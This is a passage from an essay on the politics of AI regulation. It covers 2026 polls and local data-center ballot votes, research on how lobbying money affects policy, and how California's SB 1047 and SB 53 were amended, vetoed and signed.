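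Future generations cannot join an advocacy group, so benefits reserved for members cannot attract them. Only patrons can fund advocacy on their behalf, and they have been generous. AI safety groups have far more grant money than most groups that speak for living workers, and their main argument is that a catastrophe could prevent future generations from ever existing. But nobody can check whether these groups represent future people well, because future people, unlike union members, cannot vote out leaders or leave. Their interests are also open to dispute. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI's risks, told senators that the most advanced AI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion. If he is right, most of that gain would go to people not yet born, so an AI company that opposes delay can also claim to speak for them.

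A 2015 law in Wales created a commissioner for future generations, who reviews the decisions of public bodies and can make recommendations but cannot overrule them. The office is publicly funded, so it does not need private donors.

### The neighbors who organized

People who live near proposed data centers won almost every vote they forced or faced on November 3, 2026, though most of them have no lobbyist and they are up against some of the largest companies in the world. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states. Voters sided against data centers in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ohio had 21 measures and Illinois had seven.

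Mahoney (2026) also counts 10 states in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, but Ruddock (2026) counts 13 in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, perhaps because she includes votes on other dates.

Not all the measures were bans. Trapnell lists four Ohio towns that banned data centers using more than 25 megawatts and five that banned them outright. A Wisconsin community will require voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. Several of the Illinois votes were only advisory. The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down extra reviews for industrial projects in general. So "40 of 41" fairly summarizes what voters thought but overstates how many projects the votes will stop.

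The towns were not a random sample either. Mahoney reports that citizens, not elected officials, started more than half of the measures, and people are more likely to collect signatures where they expect to win. Other evidence suggests the results would have been similar elsewhere. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which large majorities opposed a data center being built in their community, both nationally and in every Senate battleground. Most Republicans were also opposed.

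Olson's theory fits this case better than it may seem to, because a data center's neighbors are few, each can have a lot to lose, and they notice who shows up. The law also makes it easy for them to act. In Ohio, a petition from 10 percent of a city's voters can put a charter amendment on the ballot, so in a town with 4,000 voters a few volunteers need at most 400 signatures. Changing California law by ballot measure took about 550,000 signatures in 2026, which usually means paying people to collect them. That is one reason the fight over chatbots and children involved OpenAI's money, while the fight in Granville, Ohio, did not need any.

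Residents got some organized help from Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan volunteer movement. According to Ruddock, it backed charter amendments in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed, several with more than 70 percent of the vote. On the other side, Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, spent at least $2.54 million on television, according to an analysis Ruddock cites. Money could not easily sway a local vote when voters understood the question and felt strongly about it.

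Quick success depended on having a vote before construction. In Memphis, Black-led groups such as Memphis Community Against Pollution had to fight xAI's data center after the company had already moved in. Mahoney traces much of the national movement to that fight and writes that developers are more likely to choose communities of color. People who live a hundred miles from any data center and pay slightly higher electricity bills are a more typical diffuse group. Most states appoint the officials who set electricity rates, but some elect them, which gives these customers an easy way to push back. In Georgia, Democrats flipped two seats on the Public Service Commission in 2025 and a third in 2026, which gave them control for the first time since 1996. Ruddock credits the 2025 wins to anger over data centers and utility bills.

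Towns do not vote on safety rules for frontier models. The people who would benefit from those rules live everywhere, and they have no local project to meet about.

### What the public wants and how much it cares

Polls are the main evidence about people who never lobby, comment or testify. Nearly all the 2026 polls point in the same direction, though their questions differ in ways that can affect the numbers. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 people in October. In it, 76 percent of respondents and 68 percent of Republicans said government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 78 percent of respondents said the same about data centers. Because the question was about what government fails to do, the answers may also reflect general irritation with government, which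 59 percent of respondents did not trust at all on data centers.

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 66 percent in favor of more regulation and 12 percent in favor of less. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, from a firm whose polls often lean Republican, also found that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted government regulation of AI. Their agreement is better evidence than either number alone. MediaPost's *Poll: Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reported a higher share, 74 percent, in favor of regulation by a bipartisan government agency, perhaps because the word "bipartisan" makes the proposal more appealing.

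*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly, 8 percent too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace. Large majorities in both parties wanted government to make human control of AI a priority, and Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to say the same of promoting innovation. None of these questions asked people to choose between human control and innovation, or whether Congress should override state laws, which is what the lobbyists are fighting over.

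Voters care about AI less than about most of the issues that decide elections, but the gap is closing. Navigator Research asked people to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 21 percent in October 2026, about the same as crime or taxes, while 61 percent chose inflation and the cost of living. The economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest in Gallup's pre-election poll (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026). More than half of voters told the CBS News exit pollsters that data centers were a major factor in their vote. These results are compatible because voters can call any number of things a major factor, but could pick only five issues in the Navigator poll.

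Neither party clearly gains from the issue. Rasmussen found a significant advantage for Democrats among voters, while the AP-NORC poll found that 23 percent of adults trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. Many of the people who want regulation therefore have no party they expect to deliver it. A legislator who votes for a weak bill can lose these people's support only if they hear about the vote. For most AI bills, they would have to hear about it from an organization, and many of them don't have one.

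## What studies of earlier issues found about money and policy

Public opinion and spending totals don't show whether the money changed any law. There are too few AI bills to answer that question statistically, but political scientists and economists have studied it for decades on older issues, from sugar subsidies to climate change. Most found that money influences policy less than people suppose, though some found that it has enough influence to be well worth spending.

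### Friends, likely winners and missing votes

Legislators who receive money from an industry tend to vote with it. The money may have changed their votes, but donors also have reason to give to candidates who already agree with them, to help keep them in office. Gifts and votes would then be correlated even if no gift changed a vote. Conversely, if donors focus on legislators whose support is uncertain, recipients may seem less supportive of the industry than colleagues who received nothing, even if the gifts worked.

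Lobbyists also choose which policies to lobby on. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Kang (2015) tracked 538 energy policies that Congress considered in 2007 and 2008 and recorded whether four industry coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) lobbied on each.

| Which coalitions lobbied | Policies | Became law |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 0% |
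| Opponents only | 68 | 4.4% |
| Supporters only | 225 | 8.4% |
| Both sides | 167 | 13.8% |

Policies with lobbying on both sides passed more often than policies with supporters alone. This is more likely because both sides lobby when a policy has a real chance of passing than because opposition helps it pass.

Most researchers have studied recorded votes, which are public and easy to count. But 387 of Kang's 538 policies, or 72 percent, never reached the floor of either chamber. If lobbyists killed some of them in committee, a study of votes would miss their greatest successes. Policies also move between bills. Congress put a solar tax credit into the 2008 bank bailout after an energy bill containing it failed. Kang tracked each policy across bills by comparing the wording of their sections. Only 5 of the 445 bills became law, but 45 of the policies did.

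### The advantage of leaving things alone

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues chose 98 issues at random from those that Washington lobbyists were working on, because famous fights are not representative. They interviewed the main advocates and followed each issue from 1999 to 2002. According to the publisher's summary on Chicago Reference, 60 percent of the campaigns failed to change policy, and differences in resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure.

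One reason is that each side of an issue usually included both well-funded and poorly funded groups, as Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues explained when they looked back 20 years later. A large company and a small charity that wanted the same policy would therefore win or lose together.

The other reason is that existing policy is hard to change. Congress has little time, so a proposal can fail because nobody gets around to it. A bill also has to get through committees, two chambers and the president. If it had to pass six such points with an 80 percent chance at each, it would become law only 26 percent of the time, and its opponents would need to win just once. Opponents can also simply argue that nobody knows what the change would do. In an earlier paper on the same issues, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2006) reported that defenders of existing policy do far less than challengers.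 Money did seem to help defenders a little. Kang, summarizing the 2009 book, describes a modest link between a group's resource advantage and its success when it favored the status quo.

The 60 percent figure is not evidence that lobbying fails, because a failed campaign to change policy is a success for whoever wanted no change. The weak link with resources is also consistent with a few groups being powerful. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that total spending on the two sides can cancel out while a small top tier of interests still tends to get what it wants.

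The more serious weakness is that Baumgartner and colleagues drew their issues from lobbyists, so the sample excluded any issue that nobody could afford to lobby on. They recognized this problem. According to a review for the Cato Institute, they concluded that money guarantees a place in the policy process, and that the issues of the poor are absent from the congressional agenda. A random sample of AI lobbying would likewise include few issues that matter mainly to non-union workers.

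### Small odds on large stakes

Comparing winners with losers cannot show the effect of a dollar of lobbying, so Kang estimated it with a version of the contest model. In this version, each policy starts with some chance of becoming law, which depends on its content and on public opinion, and the four coalitions' spending shifts that chance. Lobbying reports do not break down spending by policy, so Kang inferred the breakdown from the model's rule that the last dollar spent brings back exactly one dollar.

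Kang's model raises spending to an estimated power of about 0.29, lower than the 1 in Tullock's basic formula or the one half tried earlier. Doubling a coalition's spending therefore adds only 22 percent to its impact. On average, lobbying moved a policy's chance of becoming law by 0.05 percentage points, with a plausible range from 0.02 to 0.4. A lone opponent spending $3 million could cut an otherwise certain policy's chance by 1.2 points, while a lone supporter spending the same on an otherwise hopeless policy would add 0.05 points. This gap is consistent with a status quo advantage, but it disappears when Kang uses a different formula for the effect of spending.

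Even so, Kang estimated that lobbying earned average returns of 137 to 152 percent, because the average policy was worth more than $500 million to a coalition.

An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a bill is worth $1 billion to an industry, and $1 million of lobbying raises the bill's chance of passing from 10 percent to 10.2 percent. The extra 0.2 percentage points are worth $2 million on average (0.002 × $1 billion), so the industry earns a 100 percent return on its lobbying. Yet the lobbying would change the outcome for only one in 500 such bills on average.

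A payer needs a stake of at least $500 million to break even. If one of the five AI firms in the earlier example, with $200 million at stake, paid alone, it would get back $400,000 on average, $600,000 less than it spent. If all five shared the cost, they would double their money on average. A patron who valued the outcome at $50 million would get back 10% of the money spent. When each effort raises the odds of success only slightly, lobbying favors the largest companies and the best-organized trade associations.

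Effects this small are also nearly impossible to detect. If 8.4 percent of policies normally pass, a researcher would need about 300,000 policies with the extra lobbying and 300,000 without it to reliably detect a difference of 0.2 percentage points, but Congress introduced about 11,000 bills in the two years Kang studied.

Kang's method is partly circular. If coalitions stop spending when the last dollar earns a dollar, and earlier dollars earn more, lobbying will look profitable almost by assumption. In this model, a company that wastes money on lobbyists looks the same as one whose lobbyists are worth the fee. Kang also took the list of introduced policies as given, so the estimates leave out any proposal that lobbyists kept off the agenda. Kang warns against concluding that a ban on lobbying would leave laws unchanged.

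### A climate bill that almost passed

The estimates can be much larger for a single closely contested bill. The Waxman–Markey bill of 2009, which would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions, passed the House but failed in the Senate. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on it, about 14 percent of all federal lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010, according to Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy*.

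Meng and Rode (2019) identified which companies stood to gain or lose from the Waxman–Markey climate bill by tracking how their share prices moved as the bill's odds of passage improved in a prediction market. They then compared each company's expected gain or loss with its lobbying. Companies that expected to gain spent more, according to the University of Chicago's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, but companies that expected to lose lobbied more effectively. Using a game-theoretic model, Meng and Rode calculated that lobbying overall cut the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, from 55 to 42 percent according to Big Think. They put the expected climate damage at $60 billion, about 85 times what the companies spent.

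The 13-point effect is about 240 times Kang's average, but the climate bill also attracted about 1,500 times as much money as the roughly $450,000 that Kang's coalitions spent on each policy they lobbied on. The two results are therefore closer than they look, because a power below 1 implies that the effect grows more slowly than spending.

The estimated 13-point fall in the bill's chances, from 55 to 42 percent, comes from a model of that bill alone and covers only publicly listed companies. Nobody can check the estimate because the event happened only once. Meng also lists other reasons for the defeat: Democrats lost their filibuster-proof majority after Senator Edward Kennedy died, President Obama put health care first, and the Tea Party movement was growing.

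### Help for people who already agree

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which is puzzling if their job is to change minds. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) proposes that lobbyists usually provide free labor on one issue to legislators who care about many and have too few staff hours for any of them.

Suppose a senator already favors preemption of state AI laws, but her only technology adviser can spend just five hours a week on it. A trade association sends her draft language, a legal memo and a list of undecided colleagues with their objections. She would have voted for preemption anyway, and she makes no deal with the association. But its help lets her introduce the bill, answer the objections and get a hearing, none of which she might have done otherwise.

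If lobbyists' help changes how hard legislators work and not how they vote, that would explain why groups with no campaign money, such as think tanks, get meetings so easily. It would also mean that studies of votes understate the effect of lobbying. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try persuasion only when a legislator has weak views, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt, a combination they consider uncommon.

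Public-interest groups can give the same kind of help, but businesses can afford to give more of it. Hall and Deardorff describe the result as a paradox: "Representation is compromised without individual representatives being compromised." A rule against trading votes for money would not prevent this. The harm depends partly on whether the free labor lets a legislator move her own staff to neglected issues or ties them more closely to the lobbyist's issues, a question Hall and Deardorff leave open.

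Their article offers a theory to fit patterns that earlier researchers had found, but no new test of it. Testing the theory would require measuring legislators' effort, such as the amendments they draft and the colleagues they recruit, much of which leaves no public record.

### Why so little money?

In 1972 Gordon Tullock asked why Americans spent only about $200 million on campaigns when government decisions were worth hundreds of billions. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002), in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, found that the puzzle remained 30 years later. In 2000, defense contractors and their employees gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties, while the government bought $134 billion of defense goods. By one published estimate, $192,000 in contributions saved the sugar program in a 1985 vote and brought producers more than $5 billion over five years.

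Forty percent of the 500 largest companies had no PAC, and the average PAC gift to a congressional candidate was $1,700, when the law allowed $10,000. If contributions really returned 26,000 to 1, every industry would have given more until the price went up.

Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that contributions buy very little. They reviewed nearly 40 studies of contributions and congressional votes, and in about three out of four instances the money had no statistically significant effect or an effect in the wrong direction. They also tested how corporate PAC money affected how often House members voted with the U.S. Chamber of Commerce between 1978 and 1994. With the usual controls, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a change of at most 2 points on a 100-point scale, while a change of party moved the score by more than 30 points. When they compared each member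 only with that member's own record over time, the effect of money disappeared.

"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" argues that most people give to campaigns for the same reasons they give to charity. About 21 million Americans contributed in the 2000 elections, and their average contribution of $115 was too small to buy a subsidy. Executives at 12 large corporations gave about 0.05 percent of their pay, close to the share of national income that went to campaigns.

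Industries also spend so little partly because money changes their odds of success only slightly. In the invented example, the industry's first $1 million returned $2 million. If impact grows as slowly as Kang estimated, a second million would add about 0.04 percentage points to the odds, worth $440,000. The industry would therefore lose money by spending more, even though $1 million is only a tenth of a percent of what is at stake.

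The study's main limit is that it covers an earlier period, when nearly all campaign money came in legally capped gifts and the researchers could argue that no single donor mattered much to a candidate. Four people have since given $75 million to one AI network. They might still be giving out of conviction or for pleasure, but a candidate has more reason to notice a donor who can outspend the whole campaign. The evidence also concerns votes, so it cannot rule out the kind of help that Hall and Deardorff describe.

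### Who gets the meeting

Campaign contributions may help donors get access to lawmakers even if they don't change votes. Kalla and Broockman tested this in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, the first randomized experiment on the subject. In the summer of 2013 a liberal group, CREDO Action, asked 191 House offices of one party to meet with about a dozen of its local members, all of whom had donated to campaigns, to discuss a bill to ban a chemical. The email called these members "local campaign donors" for a randomly chosen third of the offices and "local constituents" for the rest.

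About half of the offices agreed to a meeting whether the emails called the attendees donors or constituents, but donors met with senior people more often. The representative or the chief of staff attended 12.5 percent of the time for donors and 2.4 percent for constituents. The emails never stated that anyone had given to that legislator. In a short summary of the work, Kalla and Broockman point out that the attendees were ordinary people, and they expect big donors to get access far more easily.

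Because the emails were assigned to offices at random, friendship between donors and legislators cannot explain the difference in access. But the main comparison is between 8 meetings among the 64 offices whose email mentioned donors and 3 among the other 127, for one group and one bill. An office may also have read "donors" as a sign that the group cared more about the issue. Nine legislators signed on to the bill during the experiment, at the same rate in both sets of offices, and Congress never voted on it. The experiment is good evidence that donors get better access, but it provides almost no evidence about what that access achieves.

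### Advertising where voters know less

Super PACs can affect policy in a different way, by changing who wins elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. In a typical experiment, a campaign contacts a random set of voters by mail, by phone or at the door, and researchers compare their choices with those of voters who weren't contacted. In general elections, the average effect on the choice of candidate was zero. Contact months before the election often persuaded people, but the effect faded before they voted.

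Kalla and Broockman attribute this to party labels, since by November most voters know which party they prefer and have heard the arguments. Campaigns did persuade voters when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the opponent had worked hard to find the few voters who might switch. They also persuaded people in primaries and ballot measures, where there is no party label to follow.

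These studies' main weakness for judging AI money is that they had little evidence on television advertising, which super PACs usually rely on. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw filled much of that gap in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022). They studied elections from 2000 to 2018, from president down to state treasurer, partly by comparing neighboring counties that saw different numbers of advertisements because they belonged to different television markets. Advertising moved votes at every level, but much more in lower-level races than in presidential ones. It worked mainly by persuading voters, not by bringing supporters to the polls. Campaigns do not place advertisements at random, though, and even careful comparisons across a market border can pick up other local differences. The effects depend on how much more one side advertises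 than the other, so two equal budgets may largely cancel out.

Both results support spending early on little-known candidates. On this evidence, the AI committees were sensible to concentrate on primaries in 2026.

### Whose wishes become law

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page made the broadest claim about unequal influence in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in federal policy. For each, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and at the 90th income percentile, noted which powerful interest groups took a side, and checked whether the change happened within four years.

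"Testing Theories of American Politics," a 2014 paper by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, found that the views of middle-income Americans had almost no independent effect on policy after accounting for the views of affluent Americans and the positions of organized groups. Changes that one in five affluent people favored happened about 18 percent of the time, while those that four in five favored happened about 45 percent of the time. Organized groups also had influence, and business groups had more than mass-membership groups.

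The two income groups usually agreed, however, so it is hard to estimate each group's influence with any statistical model. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the model tends to understate the influence of the middle by a wide margin. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found in 2017 that the middle and the affluent were on opposite sides of only 185 of the 1,779 questions. On those, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent.

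That is close to even, but it does not fully refute the original claim, because the model used the strength of support, not just which side had a majority. The data also contain no dollar amounts, and the interest-group measure counts organizations on each side regardless of what they spent. Affluent people also vote more, write to officials more and belong to the same social circles as officials, so their success would not by itself show that money was the cause.

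### What carries over to AI policy

The advantage of the status quo should carry over best to AI policy, because it comes from how Congress works. It can also work against AI companies, since a federal law that overrode the states would have to clear every committee and vote, just as a federal safety law would. Companies can expect to block a safety law more easily than they can win a law overriding the states. Kang also followed the 493 policies that failed in 2007 and 2008 for four more years. Only two became law, both about oil spills, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. This should discourage safety advocates who hope that a failed bill will pass next time, although Wilson would have predicted that a disaster could help a bill pass.

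Help for friendly legislators may matter more on AI than it did on energy. Few congressional offices can draft rules for testing a frontier model on their own, so an offer to draft them is unusually valuable. AI is also a newer issue on which many legislators have not yet taken firm positions, so more of them should have the weak preferences on which Hall and Deardorff think persuasion can work.

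The old studies are a poorer guide to the super PACs' threat to legislators. Most of the research on contributions predates unlimited spending, and none of these studies measures whether a legislator drops a bill after seeing a colleague attacked. The threat could work even if the advertisements do not sway voters, as long as legislators believe they do. The experiments imply that a legislator in a safe seat has much more reason to worry about the primary than about the general election.

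If AI lobbying changes a bill's chances of passing by a fraction of a percentage point, there will never be enough AI bills to prove it. Unlike a pass rate, though, a bill's history can show which clauses were removed, when, and who had asked for their removal.

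## State AI safety bills in California and New York

Legislators in California and New York passed three bills on frontier models in 2024 and 2025. Surviving drafts, letters and committee analyses make it possible to trace many of the clauses. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signed a milder successor, SB 53, exactly a year later. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December, after legislators agreed to rewrite most of it. All three bills passed their legislatures even though Olson's theory implies that none should have got far, since each imposed costs on a few companies for the benefit of nearly everyone.

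### How SB 1047 changed

SB 1047 grew out of personal contacts as well as organized lobbying. Its author, Democratic State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, had attended salons where young researchers and activists discussed the future of AI, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*. Three nonprofits sponsored the bill, which in California means helping to write it and campaigning for it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (now Encode AI) and Economic Security California Action, which was mainly worried about the market power of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

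The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the March draft of the bill, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or likely to perform as well as those. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", such as making it much easier to kill many people with a biological weapon or to do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks. If so, the developer had to certify this under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. Otherwise it had to write a safety protocol, build in a way to shut the model down, and hold the model back if an unreasonable risk remained. Fines could reach 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, and 30 percent for a repeat violation.

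The committee listed 41 supporters, including the sponsors, and nine opponents. The supporters were mostly safety groups and small technology firms, along with one union body, a council of iron workers. All nine opponents were business associations, such as the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, and no AI developer had registered under its own name. By the time of the veto, 165 companies and organizations had registered opposition, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Registering takes little more than a letter, so the total is a poor measure of how strongly each one objected.

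The California Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, and in June an Assembly committee made it stricter. By then the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which answered some complaints about startups. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes amendments that required outside audits from 2028 and removed the exemption for developers who certified in advance that a model was safe. Developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

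Companies had more success in August, when Wiener amended the bill. Anthropic had written to him in July that it could not support the bill without changes to "rigid, ambiguous, or burdensome rules", KQED reported. Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division and the criminal penalty for perjury, and he narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. He accepted several of Anthropic's suggestions, according to Fortune (2024), and the company concluded that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh the costs". This is the clearest case in the three histories of a named company asking for changes and getting them.

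The other large developers still opposed the bill. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) describes the long letters that Meta, Microsoft and Google had sent about testing requirements and the cost to startups. After the August changes, OpenAI wrote that regulation belonged to the federal government and that companies would leave California, according to Fortune. Two days later, the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill. If so, the coalition's real objection was to a state law of this kind, and amendments could not have satisfied it. The commentary *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* raised that suspicion by asking OpenAI whether it would support the same bill as a federal law.

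Two provisions drew little opposition. Chamber of Progress, which opposed the bill, praised its plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, and Meta, Microsoft and Google barely mentioned whistleblower protections in their letters. Both provisions became law in SB 53, though the whistleblower protections were narrower.

The Assembly approved SB 1047 by 41 votes to 9, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). Olson's theory would not have predicted a majority, but it allows for organizing by grant-funded nonprofits, which is what happened here. The contest model is harder to apply, because legislators who expected the governor to veto a popular bill could vote for it with little risk.

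### What the California register can settle

California's quarterly lobbying reports list the bills that an employer worked on but, like the federal reports, do not divide the total among them.

Google's lobbying total for the third quarter of 2024 could easily be mistaken for spending on SB 1047, which passed the legislature and was vetoed in those months. The company reported more than $10.7 million, the largest quarterly total in a decade, but CalMatters (2024) found that the Computer & Communications Industry Association received $7 million of this and the California Taxpayers Association received $2.75 million. Those two groups spent $9.7 million on media consulting and ran advertisements against two bills that would have made technology companies pay for journalism. That leaves roughly $1 million for SB 1047 and everything else, and Google's report listed more than 30 bills, according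 to LAist. A later CalMatters analysis, published in Piedmont Exedra as *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026), describes Google's 2024 spending as $10 million to defeat AI regulations and a journalism bill, although most of it went toward opposing the journalism bills.

Google also gave a total of $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor on September 13. The Legislature had already passed SB 1047, so the money could not have bought votes on it, though it might have rewarded some legislators for their votes.

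OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist in spring 2024 and spent nearly $140,000 on lobbying in California that year. Anthropic, the company with the most documented influence on the text of SB 1047, reported no state lobbying in 2024. It first reported lobbying expenses in California for 2025, when it spent more than $200,000. Wiener needed a leading developer to say that his bill was workable, and only Anthropic was offering to. For scale, all interests together spent $545 million lobbying California's government in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Energy, Tech Led Lobbying Spending of $545 Million in California* (2025).

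### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

The simplest explanation for Newsom's veto is that the companies persuaded him, and their letters and 165 registered allies support it, but the same lobbying had failed to stop the Legislature. A governor has more reason than legislators to fear the threat in OpenAI's letter that companies would leave. The bill's sponsors noted in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that 32 of Forbes' top 50 AI companies were in California. Political scientists use the term "structural power" when officials protect an industry because the economy depends on it, whether or not it lobbies. Lobbying registers don't record this influence, and outsiders can't distinguish it from an honest concern for jobs and tax revenue.

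Newsom gave different reasons. His veto message warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2024), and that a bill aimed at the largest models could therefore give false comfort. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when they did basic tasks. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) focuses on the second objection, attributing the veto to the bill being too broad and not based on risk.

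Newsom's first complaint about SB 1047 was that it would miss a small company with a dangerous specialized model. SB 53, which the same senator wrote and Newsom signed, has the same gap. Like SB 1047, it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also reserves its full duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If that gap had been Newsom's main worry, he should have vetoed SB 53 too.

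Opposition from Democrats in Congress made it politically easier for Newsom to veto the bill. Eight of California's House Democrats, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, asked him to veto it, and Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". They had no formal power over a state bill, but a Democratic governor had good reason to avoid a quarrel with them. Lofgren and Khanna represented parts of Silicon Valley, so company pressure may have reached Newsom partly through them, and their opposition is not wholly separate evidence of what influenced him.

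Researchers were split as well. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, supported the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, opposed it and worried that it would harm open-source models. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's startup, but many academics without such ties shared her concern. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) notes that the bill produced unusual alliances in academia, industry and government. After the veto, Newsom recruited Li and other academics to advise the state. He had signed 17 other AI bills in the month before the veto, so he was not opposed to all AI regulation.

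The best evidence about why SB 1047 was vetoed is how SB 53 differs from it. SB 53 has no oversight board, outside audits or ban on releasing unsafe models, and its fines are much smaller. The provisions that were dropped or weakened would have burdened developers most. These changes are consistent with both company pressure and a governor worried about the state's economy, and the record is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

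### SB 53

Wiener's second bill at first covered only whistleblower protections and plans for CalCompute, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May 2025. In July he added requirements that developers publish safety plans and report incidents (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). He was following *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Newsom had set up after the veto. The report's reviewers included Bengio. Economic Security California Action and Encode, which had sponsored the first bill, also sponsored this one, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor. Encode and the Secure AI Project were on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant list that year.

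The table follows the main clauses from the July draft, using the San Francisco Public Press' account.

| Clause | July 2025 | As signed | Who is on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest fine | $10 million | $1 million | Nobody has claimed the change |
| Stolen or altered model weights | Report if the event could create a safety risk | Report only if someone dies or is injured | The Secure AI Project explained why such theft matters |
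| Outside audits | Required | Removed | Newsom's advisers had recommended them |
| Whistleblower protection | A wider group of workers | Employees in critical safety roles, no contractors | Nobody has claimed the change |
| Catastrophe threshold | 100 deaths | 50 people killed or seriously injured | Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had questioned the number 100 |

Most of these edits came in two rounds, the first after secret deliberations in the Assembly's appropriations committee, which released the bill on August 29, and the second on September 5. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details, and his staff declined to explain individual edits. His spokesman, Erik Mebust, said only that they came out of talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical help and Wiener held talks with TechNet, but no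 public document links Anthropic or TechNet to a particular deletion.

Another concession is easier to trace to industry opposition. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general read unredacted safety plans, a provision the state Chamber of Commerce opposed. Under SB 53, a company can redact trade secrets if it gives a reason, and the state has no power to check the redacted text.

OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they met federal or European standards. Its letter did not name SB 53, according to the TechCrunch report *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*. SB 53 partly allows what OpenAI requested, since the state's emergency office may accept equivalent federal rules on reporting incidents. Andreessen Horowitz argued that state AI bills risked violating the constitutional limits on regulating interstate commerce. Google took no public position on SB 53, and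 Anthropic was the only large developer to endorse it.

Meta spent at least $4.6 million on state lobbying in 2025, far more than in any earlier year, and Google spent more than $3.5 million, while TechEquity, a nonprofit that favors AI regulation, spent nearly $200,000 on state issues. Meta also put $20 million into a committee to elect California candidates who wanted fewer AI rules. Government Technology's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* describes a last-ditch effort against SB 53 that cost millions of dollars. Newsom could not run for governor again, so Meta's election money mainly threatened legislators, but they passed the bill 57 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate.

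If spending had decided the outcome, Newsom would have been more likely to veto a bill in 2025 than in 2024, but he signed one. One possible explanation is that the companies had already got what they wanted in the text. Another is that the politics had changed. In 2024, the bill's opponents argued that President Biden's executive order already required developers of risky models to report to the federal government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so California's Democrats had one less reason to wait. A third explanation is that Newsom's advisers had given him a middle position he could sign into law. This explains the law's content well, except that he signed it without the audits his advisers wanted.

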